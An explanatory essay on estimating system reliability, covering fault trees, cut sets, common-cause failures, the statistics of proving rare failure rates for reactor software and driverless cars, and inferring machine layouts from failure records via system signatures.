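# Estimating the reliability of systems whose parts are inferred from their behaviour

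## How failure probabilities are calculated when the design is known

*Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function for at least a given time under specified conditions. If a product is cheap and plentiful, engineers can estimate this probability by running many copies and counting the failures. Wilson and colleagues had to assess nuclear weapons and munitions, for which full system tests are scarce and sometimes nonexistent. In such cases, engineers usually calculate the system's failure probability from the failure probabilities of its parts.

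The methods come from American missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recounts that an early calculation for the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them home, and that this discouraged NASA from such calculations until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry adopted the methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the standard guide, *Fault Tree Handbook*, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

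All these calculations start from a design document containing drawings, a parts list and failure data. Many systems have no such document, or none that anyone should trust. The installer of an old boiler may have left no plans, the engineers of an online service may have lost track of some of its dependencies, and the parts of a neural network were arranged by training rather than by a designer. The parts and connections then have to be inferred from behaviour, and it is far from obvious that an estimate based on that inference is better than one from simply counting failures. To judge that, we need to know which inputs the calculation uses when the design is known, and how wrong the answer is when one of them is bad.

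### Demands and the conditions of use

Reliability over a period of time is a suitable measure for a pump that runs all day. A relief valve or an emergency shutdown system mostly sits idle until it is needed, so the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on one randomly drawn demand. In an example with two valves, Stamatelatos and colleagues assume that a valve fails to open on 1 demand in 10,000 and fails to close on 2 in 10,000.

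"Randomly drawn" hides an assumption, because requests differ and some are harder than others. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, introduced a systematic way to determine the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the requests a system receives in use. If a share $\pi_r$ of requests is of kind $r$, and the system fails on a fraction $f_r$ of those, then

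$$P(\text{failure on demand}) = \sum_r \pi_r f_r .$$

If the $\pi_r$ change, the calculated failure probability can change even when the system stays the same. Briand (2010), teaching software reliability, therefore insists that tests must resemble conditions in the field, with test cases drawn at random from a model of how people will use the product.

### From the parts to the whole

For example, a small system that supplies water on demand might have a controller, A, and two pumps, B and C, either of which can deliver all the water alone. On each demand, A fails with probability 0.001 and each pump fails with probability 0.01.

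Engineers describe the layout with a structure function, a rule that gives, for every combination of working and failed parts, whether the whole system works. In the notation of Rausand, in *Structure Analysis*, $x_i$ is 1 if part $i$ works and 0 if it has failed, and $\phi(x)$ is 1 if the system works and 0 if it does not. Two layouts do most of the work. Series parts must all work for the system to work, so $\phi$ is their product:

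$$\phi(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n .$$

With fully redundant parts one is enough, and the system fails only if every one of them fails:

$$\phi(x) = 1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_n) .$$

A k-out-of-n system works if at least $k$ of its $n$ parts work. The extremes are series systems, where $k = n$, and fully redundant systems, where $k = 1$.

The water supply needs the controller and at least one pump, which gives

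$$\phi(x) = x_A\,(x_B + x_C - x_B x_C) .$$

The reliability is the probability that $\phi$ equals 1. Course notes from the University of Texas define parts as independent when the chance of one part failing does not depend on the state of another. If the parts are independent, an engineer can calculate the reliability by replacing each part's $x$ with that part's probability of working. This gives $0.999 \times (0.99 + 0.99 - 0.9801) = 0.9989$, so the system fails on about 11 in 10,000 demands. The controller causes about 10 of those failures, and both pumps failing together causes about 1.

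For a pure series system, the same substitution gives a reliability equal to the product of the parts' reliabilities. This is called Lusser's product law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. For example, if a hundred parts in series each work 99 times in 100, the system works only about 37 times in 100.

For $n$ independent, identical parts with probability $p$ of working, a k-out-of-n system has reliability

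$$R = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} .$$

A system that has three pumps and needs two of them fails with probability 0.000298 if each pump fails independently with probability 0.01. That is about three times the failure probability of a system that has two such pumps and needs only one.

### Block diagrams, cut sets and fault trees

A reliability block diagram is a drawing of the structure function. Each part is a block, and the system works if a path runs from the left side to the right through working blocks only. In the water supply, the line passes through A and then splits into two branches, one through B and one through C. The University of Oslo textbook on the subject warns against reading such a diagram as a picture of the machine, since a complicated system may need the same part drawn in several places.

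For calculation it often helps to list the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of parts whose joint failure brings the system down: put any one of them back in working order and the rest no longer suffice. The water supply has two, {A} and {B, C}. If the parts fail independently, the probability of a cut set is the product of its parts' failure probabilities, and the sum over all the minimal cut sets approximates the failure probability of the system:

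$$P(\text{failure}) \approx q_A + q_B q_C = 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011 .$$

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts the rare cases where both sets fail at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate when the individual failure probabilities are below about 0.1.

Cut sets also handle layouts that can't be described as a combination of series and redundant groups. Rausand's example is the bridge, which has two parallel lines of two parts each and a fifth part linking the lines. It has two minimal cut sets of two parts and two of three parts, so if each part fails with probability 0.01, the bridge fails with probability of about 0.0002. Large systems have far more minimal cut sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention fault trees with over a million, for which software drops every set whose probability is below a cutoff, such as one in a trillion.

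A fault tree displays the same logic from the side of failure. The analyst picks one undesired event, the top event, and works backwards to its immediate causes, then to the causes of those, until the events are simple enough to have failure data. Gates join the events. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. With independent inputs the formulas are

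$$P(\text{AND}) = P(B)\,P(C), \qquad P(\text{OR}) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B) .$$

Fault trees and success diagrams use opposite gates for the same parts, so they are easy to confuse. In a fault tree, redundant pumps B and C meet at an AND gate because they fail to deliver water only if both fail. In a success diagram, they meet at an OR gate because water flows if either works. Parts in series are joined by OR in a fault tree and by AND in a success diagram. Anyone who finds "B and C joined by AND" in someone else's notes has to check which kind of diagram it is before calculating anything, since this pair's failure probability is 0.0001 if it is a fault tree and 0.0199, about 200 times higher, if it is a success diagram.

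The choice of top event can reverse the logic even within fault trees. Stamatelatos and colleagues draw a source connected to a receiver through two valves in a line. If the undesired event is no flow, it occurs when the source supplies nothing or either valve is blocked. If the undesired event is unwanted flow, it occurs only when the source and both valves let it through. The valves are series parts for the first event and redundant parts for the second, so the structure function depends on the definition of failure as well as the system.

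Fault trees are harder to evaluate when one event feeds several branches. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2023) gives the example of a small aircraft that needs one of its two engines, where each engine stops if its rotor fails or the single shared tank is empty. If, for illustration, each rotor fails with probability 0.4 and the tank is empty with probability 0.3, each engine stops with probability 0.58. Multiplying the two engine probabilities as if they were independent gives a 0.34 chance that both stop, but the correct figure is 0.412 because an empty tank stops both. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg proves that exact calculation for trees with such shared events is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This is rarely an obstacle in practice, since good approximations and heuristics exist.

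### Failures with a common cause

The analyst can put the shared tank into the tree because it appears in the drawings, but many causes that make parts fail together do not appear there. A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts from one cause, and Stamatelatos and colleagues reserve the term for causes that are not already separate events in the tree. Their examples include a material flaw in every copy of a component, check valves installed backwards and never tested, several valves left in the wrong position after maintenance, and vibration or moisture that reaches all the copies. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has its analysts identify groups of parts with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually parts with similar manufacturers, maintenance or environments.

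The simplest correction is the beta factor. It is the fraction $\beta$ of a part's failures that come from a cause shared with its twins. For two redundant parts that each fail with probability $q$,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2 .$$

Suppose a tenth of the failures of pumps B and C share a cause. The first term is then 0.001 and the second 0.000081. With the controller added, the system fails on about 0.0021 of demands, nearly twice the earlier figure, although each pump on its own is as reliable as before. A third identical pump would hardly help, because a cause that disables two pumps would presumably disable all three, leaving the first term at 0.001.

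The effect grows with the amount of redundancy. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant components that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion demands. If 1% of the failures have a common cause, all three fail together once in 100,000 demands, which is 10,000 times as often. Any claim of extreme reliability through redundancy therefore depends almost entirely on $\beta$, which is hard to determine from a blueprint, so analysts estimate it from the failure history of similar parts. $\beta$ also matters when language models check one another's answers.

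### Four more ways to get the example wrong

Suppose instead that the pumps are independent but the parts list omits a relay through which the controller draws its power. The relay fails on 0.005 of demands. Because it is a series part, the system fails on about 0.0061 of demands, more than five times the calculated figure. Every number in the original calculation was right, so checking them would not have revealed the omission. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic.

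A mistake about the connections changes the estimate even more. If the site needs both pumps, B and C are in series, and the failure probability is $1 - 0.999 \times 0.99 \times 0.99$, or about 0.021. That is nineteen times the original estimate, though the parts and their failure probabilities are the same. The University of Oslo textbook proves a bound for any system whose state depends on its parts at all and in which repairing a part never does harm. The system's reliability lies between that of the same parts in series and that of the same parts with full redundancy. For A, B and C, this bounds the failure probability between one in ten million and about 0.021, so knowing how often each part fails but not the layout leaves a range of more than five powers of ten.

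Someone who correctly concludes that a system has redundancy can still get its failure probability wrong, because the probability also depends on how the redundancy is arranged. By another theorem in the same textbook, duplicating each part separately is at least as reliable as duplicating the whole system. Suppose two parts in series each fail with probability 0.01. Adding a backup for each part gives a failure probability of about 0.0002, while adding a second copy of the pair gives about 0.0004, even though both designs use four parts.

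An error in a part's failure rate affects the system's figure much more for some parts than for others. If the controller fails on 0.002 of demands rather than 0.001, the system's figure nearly doubles, to 0.0021. If pump B fails twice as often as its data sheet states, the figure rises only to 0.0012. The difference is explained by what Rausand calls a critical component. A part is critical when the other parts are in a state where the system works if and only if that part works. B is critical only when A works and C has failed, which happens on about one demand in a hundred, so an error in B's rate changes the system's figure by only a hundredth as much. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event. An investigator without a design document can therefore use rough figures for most parts, provided they know which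 parts those are, but finding that out requires knowing how the parts are connected.

The last input is the conditions of use. Suppose a tenth of the demands are heavy, and each pump fails on 0.5% of ordinary demands and 5.5% of heavy ones. Each still fails on 1% of demands on average, the figure on the data sheet, but the two pumps now tend to fail on the same demands. Even if they fail independently within each kind of demand, the probability that both fail is $0.9 \times 0.005^2 + 0.1 \times 0.055^2 = 0.000325$, more than three times the earlier 0.0001, although they share no flaw or hardware. If a dry summer then makes half of the demands heavy, the joint failure probability rises to about 0.0015 and that of the whole system to about 0.0025. Neither effect can be calculated from a data sheet that gives only one average per pump.

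A design document supplies the list of parts, their connections, their dependence on one another, their failure rates and the conditions of use. In practice, documents usually cover the dependence between parts least well.

### Records and interference

Someone who lacks part of this information can use two kinds of evidence. Passive observation means learning from records of a system that nobody interfered with, such as repair logs, outage reports or traffic data. Intervention means deliberately disabling or changing part of the system to see what happens. For example, an engineer can unplug a component or block the calls between two programs. In a neural network, ablation does this by removing or overwriting the activity of one piece.

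A structure is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would distinguish it from every alternative. More data of the same kind can't distinguish two structures that would always produce identical data. For example, an observer who sees only whether water arrives will eventually learn that the supply fails on 0.0011 of demands, but a single part with that failure probability would produce the same record. The observer can therefore estimate the failure probability well but can't determine the structure.

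The difficulty remains even when the layout is known. Take two series parts that each work on 99% of demands. The pair works on 98.01% of them, and so would a perfect part followed by one that works on 98.01%, so tests of the pair alone can never separate the two. Wilson and colleagues describe a way to use whatever partial information such tests do yield. For each test the analyst writes down which parts certainly worked, which certainly failed, and a group in which at least one part failed. With independent parts that have probabilities $p_k$ of working, the probability of such a record is

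$$\prod_{\text{worked}} p_k \;\times \prod_{\text{failed}} (1-p_k) \;\times \Big(1 - \prod_{\text{group}} p_k\Big),$$

where the last factor drops out if there is no such group. The analyst then combines these records with separate tests of the components, which supply what the system tests lack.

Suppose the water company logs the state of every part. The log will soon contain many demands on which B failed and the system still worked, and as many for C, so neither pump is a series part. The pumps may back each other up, or they may do nothing useful, and only a joint failure can show which. If the pumps fail independently, they fail together once in 10,000 demands on average. After 10,000 demands there is still a 37% chance that the log contains no joint failure, whereas an engineer allowed to switch off both pumps could find out in a minute.

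It is not always possible to tell from a log why parts fail together, however long the log gets. Suppose C fails on about 11% of the occasions when B fails, rather than the 1% expected if their failures were independent. Power surges may sometimes take out both pumps, or the failure of B may sometimes overload C. If the log records only which parts were down on each demand, both explanations can fit it perfectly. Switching off B on purpose distinguishes them, because C will then fail on about 11% of the trials if overload is to blame and on about 1% if surges are. The distinction is not needed to estimate the present failure probability, since the log already contains the joint failures, but it is needed to predict how much a surge protector would help.

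Experiments that remove or switch off a part can also miss how it affects reliability. The University of Oslo textbook describes a capacitor that protects an electrical unit from high voltage. The capacitor is irrelevant in the structure function, because the machine works whenever the unit works. An experimenter who removed it for an afternoon would probably notice nothing, and the unit would burn out some months later. Switching off a pump also doesn't show how often the pump fails by itself, or how often two pumps fail together in ordinary service. Those rates have to come from records made under the conditions in which people will use the system.

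## Counting failures without a model of the parts, in reactor software and driverless cars

An engineer who has no design document can treat the whole system as a single part, send it demands and count the failures, without inferring the design. Omitting a relay, getting the layout wrong and missing a shared cause spoiled the water-supply calculation, but such errors don't affect this method because it counts every failure, whatever the cause. That includes failures caused by design mistakes, which matter most for software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and it fails when an input triggers one.

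Counting failures has its own conditions. The test demands must follow the operational profile, the tester must notice every failure, test outcomes must be independent of each other, and the system in use must be the one that was tested.

### The number of tests

If a system fails on each demand with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets through $n$ demands without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to claim with confidence $1-\alpha$ that the failure probability is below $p$ needs enough tests that a system as bad as $p$ would pass them all with probability at most $\alpha$:

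$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p} .$$

To show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 0.001, a tester needs $\ln 100 / 0.001$, or about 4,600, demands without a failure. For a system that runs continuously, the same formula gives hours instead of demands. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

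A system can satisfy the claim and still be likely to fail such a test. One that fails once in 2,000 demands fails half as often as the claim of 0.001 allows, yet it has only a 10% chance of getting through 4,600 demands without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 44,000 demands.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give $10^{-9}$ per hour as the usual limit on catastrophic failure conditions in civil aircraft, and they don't consider it excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. This implies about 100 million hours of flying in total, so the fleet would retire with a thirtieth of the failure-free hours needed to prove that the aircraft meet the limit.

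### Attempts to get by with less testing

Butler and Finelli use a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in $10^{10}$ hours on average, so 10,000 copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Systems that receive few inputs can be tested faster. If a system gets one input a month and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Flight control software gets ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be shortened this way.

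Developers can also use reliability growth models to extrapolate from the history of bugs they have fixed. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first bug was removed and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 removals, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

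They also work out what a clean record is worth to an observer with no prior knowledge of the system. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t} ,$$

which is one half when $t = t_0$. A thousand clean hours therefore justify an even bet on a thousand more. Anyone who wants a median of a million hours from a test of a thousand has to believe in the million more or less from the outset. A developer's good track record doesn't supply that belief either. If a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ projects, the same kind of reasoning gives the next project a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 92% after ten successes.

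Redundancy does not remove the need to count very rare failures. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output, each of which fails on one execution in a million. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3 executions in a trillion, or about $10^{-8}$ per hour at one execution a second. Without independence, the hourly rate could be anything from zero to about 0.01. To narrow that range, the tester has to measure how often versions fail together, but in an acceptable system these joint failures are as rare as the system failures that were too rare to count. If each version fails at $10^{-4}$ per hour and two fail together at $10^{-5}$, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failures. An analyst who then assumes independence gets $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

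I find no gap in these arguments as far as testing alone is concerned.

They concern what a tester can demonstrate, though, and a system may be far more reliable than anyone can show. Strigini (2025) notes in workshop slides how safe scheduled air travel has been. Better sampling helps at less extreme targets. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model of which inputs cause failure. They therefore need orders of magnitude fewer samples, but their estimate depends on that model.

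### Reactor protection and the worst prior

A reactor protection system acts only on demand, and testing can feasibly show whether it meets its reliability targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists the targets for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, as a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ for the software-based primary system and $10^{-4}$ for the hardwired secondary one. At 99% confidence, the formula requires about 4,600 tests for the primary system and 46,000 for the secondary.

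Assessors usually know something besides the test results, such as how carefully the developers worked. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$, and updates it with the test record. But few assessors could defend a complete distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them state only the part they can defend, then uses the prior consistent with that part that is least favourable to the reliability claim.

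An example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, shows the steps. The assessor of a simple protection system is 70% confident that its software has no faults at all, so that $p = 0$, and states nothing about how the other 30% is distributed. The claim to be supported is that $p$ is at most $b = 10^{-4}$. The least favourable prior places the whole 30% just above $b$. Such a system violates the claim but is otherwise as good as possible, and so has the best chance of slipping through the tests. After $n$ tests without failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

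$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3\,(1-b)^n} .$$

Confidence reaches 99% after about 37,500 tests, compared with 46,000 without any prior belief. If the assessor can justify only 10% initial confidence that the software is fault-free, the assessor needs about 68,000 tests. The initial confidence therefore needs as much scrutiny as the tests.

All this assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao relax the assumption with a model that has one extra number, the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. If $\lambda = 1$, the tests in a series either all succeed or all fail. A system with failure probability $p$ then passes the whole series with probability $1-p$, however long the series is. Something close to this can happen if the test cases are all too easy, or if the program that checks the answers overlooks failures.

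Salako and Zhao gave 5% probability to this kind of positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence, where successes and failures tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessor's confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. This happens because a system with any chance of failing is unlikely to survive a long enough series of independent tests, while a defective test procedure keeps producing clean results. Even a small doubt about independence can have a large effect. In one of their calculations, after 100,000 tests without failure, an assessor certain that the tests were independent could be 99% confident that $p$ was below 0.000047. If the assessor gave positive dependence a 0.35% probability, the bound rose to 0.1.

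If the assessor allows that the software may be fault-free, confidence levels off instead of collapsing. With 70% initial confidence that the software is fault-free and a 5% suspicion of positive dependence, confidence never exceeds about 93%. Once it levels off, more tests of the same kind are useless. It would be better to examine the test procedure, for instance by planting known faults to see whether it detects them.

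A single failure can add thousands of tests to the number needed to support a reliability claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the claim that a system will handle its next 46 demands with 99% probability. Under a uniform prior, which treats all values of $p$ as equally likely, supporting this claim takes 4,602 tests without failure. They then keep only the prior's probabilities that $p$ lies below $10^{-6}$, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, or above $10^{-4}$. Under the worst prior that fits those three probabilities, the claim takes 46,861 tests without failure. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 for the uniform prior and 52,320 for the worst one.

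If the upper edge of the middle range is above about 0.0002 instead of at $10^{-4}$, a single failure means the claim can never be supported. The worst prior puts the belief in the lowest range at a failure probability of zero, which the failure disproves. It can put the belief in the middle range at that range's upper edge, and no number of later successes will move it lower. At a failure probability above about 0.0002, the chance of handling 46 demands is below 99%. The claim fails because the assessor was willing to state so little, since the full uniform prior would still allow it after 9,229 tests. Salako and Muhammad accept this severity and conclude that the assessor needs stronger evidence before testing begins. They also cite 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright to explain why fixing the fault and restarting the count does not solve the problem. It is more cautious to keep the failure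 in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

### Driverless cars

Cars travel far enough for the count to include failures as well as successes. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They used the American rate for 2013, which Salako and Zhao give as 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the sample-size formula gives

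$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, and had found its cars in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

That mileage is ample for estimating how often injury crashes happen. If, for illustration, human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, they would have 270 over this distance and Waymo's cars about 49. Chance variation in a count of 49 would put the reduction between about 76% and 87%. The larger uncertainty is whether the human drivers were comparable, which depends on how well the streets were matched and how completely people report minor injuries.

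At the human rate, the same 270 million miles would produce about 2.9 fatal events. A record with none would give just under 95% confidence that the cars' rate is lower, a record with one would give 79%, and a record with two would give 56%. With one fatal event, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to reach 95%. Even if driverless cars cut deaths by the same 82% as injury crashes, there would be a 41% chance of at least one fatal event in 270 million miles. The human rate includes crashes that the driver did nothing to cause, so a fair comparison has to include them for driverless cars too.

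These calculations treat the miles as independent trials of one unchanging system. Salako and Zhao doubt that the miles are independent, since a sudden change in driving conditions can make a car make several mistakes in a row. When they allow for such dependence, a long record without any deaths eventually lowers confidence, as it did for the reactor software. A few isolated failures can raise confidence in the long run, because they rule out the possibility that the record was bound to be clean, but the assessor still needs many more miles after each failure.

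Waymo's software also changed while the miles accumulated. If a new version drives 10 million miles before the next replaces it, a fleet at the human rate would average about 0.1 fatal events over that distance, so no single version's record is long enough to establish its rate of fatal events. Combining the versions' records requires a reason to believe that each version is no worse than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability, and that the only direct way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time.

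A new type of road changes the operational profile. If a twentieth of the 270 million miles were on freeways, and no one died there, the upper bound on the freeway death rate from those miles alone would be about twenty times the human average. Miles driven without a death on city streets can't lower that bound unless failures have the same causes in both places. In November 2026, according to Fortune, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure. A good record on city streets is little help in predicting that kind of failure.

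### When a model of the parts is worth having

Popov (2012), in *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems Upgraded with Fault-Tolerant Off-the-Shelf Software*, gives two reasons for modelling the parts when an engineer knows them. First, modelling may build confidence faster than counting system failures, which takes unrealistic amounts of testing for very reliable systems. Second, an engineer who replaces one part of an old system has evidence about the parts, such as years of good service from the equipment that stays, and needs a model of how the parts combine to turn that evidence into a prior for the whole system.

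His example is an old safety system that gets a new sensor unit with two redundant channels. The old system, the two channels and the interface make four parts, each of which works or fails on a given demand. The probabilities of the 16 possible combinations add up to 1, so the assessor needs a joint prior over 15 unknown probabilities, or 31 if the states of the parts don't fully determine whether the system fails. The assessor also needs a record of which parts failed on every demand, including failures that the redundancy masked.

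Nobody can state beliefs about 15 related probabilities with much confidence. Popov therefore assumes that the interface is perfect and splits the rest into a coarse model and a detailed model, with three unknowns each. The coarse model treats the sensor unit as a single part in series with the old equipment, and the detailed model covers only the two channels. He then uses the detailed model's results for the sensor unit to correct the coarse model.

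He compared the corrected model with the coarse model and with a plain count of system failures on six sets of simulated data. He scored each by the probability it had assigned to the number of failures that came next. The corrected model did best in most cases, though often by a small margin, and in one case all three were indistinguishable. The most instructive case had 40,000 demands and two channels that often failed separately but seldom together. The coarse model was far too optimistic, and the corrected model's score was up to 7,000 times the coarse model's. The corrected model also beat the plain count at first, but the plain count became more accurate as the demands accumulated.

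Knowledge of the structure was most useful while data were scarce, and using only part of that knowledge could be worse than using none. Detailed records don't always improve the prediction. Popov recalls an earlier result, obtained with Littlewood and Strigini, that under one mathematically convenient family of priors a full record of both channels leads to exactly the same prediction as a count of system failures. In all these comparisons, the assessor knew from the start which parts were in series and which were redundant.

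## Machines whose layout is inferred from failure records

The owner of a fleet of old machines may have only failure records and no layout. The least detailed records show when each machine failed and nothing about its parts. Statisticians call such data masked.

Masking is common because diagnosis takes time. Technicians in a hurry replace every suspect part, which destroys the evidence of which one failed. Rodrigues, Pereira and Polpo (2017), in *Reliability of components of coherent systems*, analysed 172 computer hard drives that engineers had monitored for four years. A drive stops when its electronics, its head or its magnetic disc fails, so the three parts are in series. For 38% of the drives, nobody had identified which part had failed. The researchers could still estimate a lifetime distribution for each part because they knew the layout and most of the causes. An analyst who knows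 neither the layout nor the causes has only the failure times to work from.

### Which failure is the fatal one

Failure times contain some information about the layout because the layout determines how many parts must fail before the machine stops. The system signature, which Samaniego introduced in 1985, expresses this as a list of probabilities. If all parts fail independently and have the same lifetime distribution, entry $k$ is the probability that the $k$-th part failure stops the machine.

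A system of two parts in series has signature (1, 0), and a system of two redundant parts has signature (0, 1). If the three parts of the water supply were equally likely to fail in any order, its signature would be (1/3, 2/3, 0). The controller would fail first with probability 1/3, which would stop the water immediately. Otherwise a pump would fail first, and the water would stop when either of the remaining parts failed.

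Marichal, Mathonet and Spizzichino (2012), in *On modular decompositions of system signatures*, give a formula that needs only the structure function. Let $a_j$ be the share of all sets of $j$ parts that keep the system working when every other part has failed. Then, for a system of $n$ parts,

$$s_k = a_{n-k+1} - a_{n-k} .$$

The lifetime distribution doesn't appear in the formula, so the signature is a property of the layout alone.

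### Sampling over layouts

Aslett (2012), in *MCMC for Inference on Phase-type and Masked System Lifetime Models*, uses signatures to infer a machine's layout and its parts' lifetimes at the same time. The analyst lists candidate layouts, gives each a prior probability and chooses a family of lifetime distributions. The simplest is the exponential family, in which a part's failure rate stays constant as it ages. A program then repeats three steps thousands of times.

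The procedure first uses its current estimate of the parts' failure rate to calculate the probability of the recorded lifetimes under each candidate layout. It then picks a layout at random, with each layout's chance proportional to that probability times the layout's prior probability.

Next it invents the missing part lifetimes. For a machine that stopped at time $t$, it draws the number of the fatal failure. If $F$ is the probability that a part fails by time $t$, the chance that failure $k$ was the fatal one is proportional to

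$$s_k \binom{n-1}{k-1} F^{\,k-1} (1-F)^{\,n-k} .$$

When a four-part machine with signature (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0) stops at time $t$, the odds that the second failure stopped it rather than the third depend on the share of parts expected to fail by $t$. The odds are 8 to 1 if that share is a fifth and only 2 to 1 if it is half. The program then draws failure times before $t$ for the parts that had already failed and after $t$ for the survivors.

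Once the program has a lifetime for every part, it updates the failure rate with a standard calculation and starts the next round. The share of rounds in which it picks a particular layout estimates that layout's probability given the data.

Aslett tried this on 50 simulated lifetimes at a time. The candidates were the 11 four-part layouts that an engineer can draw as a network in which each part appears once. The true layout usually came out as the most probable, and sometimes as the second or third. Layouts close to pure series or full redundancy were the easiest to recover. With ten times as many lifetimes, the probabilities seemed to converge on the true layout. When the candidates were all 52 such layouts of two to five parts, the true one came first much less often. In one run, ten layouts each had a probability above 4%.

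These results depend on the assumed lifetime family. In any layout of independent, identical parts, the machine's chance of surviving to time $t$ rises steadily with each part's chance of doing so. For any record of machine lifetimes and any candidate layout, some lifetime distribution for the parts therefore reproduces the record exactly, so an analyst who allows every distribution learns nothing about the layout. Even within the exponential family, some layouts can't be distinguished from machine lifetimes alone. For example, four parts in series that each fail once a year on average give the same machine lifetimes as two in series that each fail twice a year. Only prior knowledge of the failure rate can separate them. In a harder example with repairable parts, the true layout ranked fourth of 52, and Aslett concluded that good prior knowledge of the repair rate mattered for finding the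 layout.

This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know how long more machines of the same kind will last, since they can estimate that from the recorded lifetimes. The layout is needed to predict what happens after a change, such as when a part fails or is replaced with a better one.

### Two layouts that lifetimes can't separate

Some layouts fit the failure records equally well even if the lifetime family is right and the data are unlimited. Two machines with four interchangeable parts each are an example. The paired machine works if parts 1 and 2 work, or if 3 and 4 work. The lopsided machine works if parts 1 and 2 work, if 1 and 3 work, or if 2, 3 and 4 all work.

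Both machines work with any three parts, with two of the six possible pairs, and with no single part. So $a_3 = 1$, $a_2 = 1/3$ and $a_1 = 0$, and both signatures are (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0). If each part works with probability $p$, both machines have reliability

$$p^4 + 4p^3(1-p) + 2p^2(1-p)^2 ,$$

which is 0.9639 for $p = 0.9$. They come apart when a particular part is dead and the other three still work with probability 0.9:

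| State of the machine | Paired | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|
| No part known to be dead | 0.9639 | 0.9639 |
| Part 1 dead | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Part 2 dead | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Part 3 dead | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Part 4 dead | 0.81 | 0.891 |
| One part dead, chosen at random | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Disabling a part at random and recording only whether the machine still works wouldn't help either, because the possible layouts give the same average result. The experimenter has to know which part was disabled.

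The tie also matters for maintenance. If the owner replaces part 1 with one that works 99% of the time, the failure probability drops from 0.0361 to 0.0207 in the paired machine and to 0.0126 in the lopsided one. Replacing part 4 instead would help the paired machine just as much but barely help the lopsided one.

Such ties become more common as machines gain parts. By Aslett's count, the 20 possible four-part layouts have 17 different signatures between them. Of the 180 five-part layouts, only 43 have a signature that no other layout shares. Restricting the candidates to networks in which each part appears once removes the ties among four-part layouts and excludes the lopsided machine. That restriction has to come from knowledge of how people build such machines, because it can't be inferred from the failure times.

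### Testing a layout instead of searching for one

An engineer who already suspects a particular layout has an easier task. The engineer can test the parts separately to estimate their failure probabilities, use the suspected layout to predict the failure probability of the whole system, and check that prediction by testing the whole system repeatedly.

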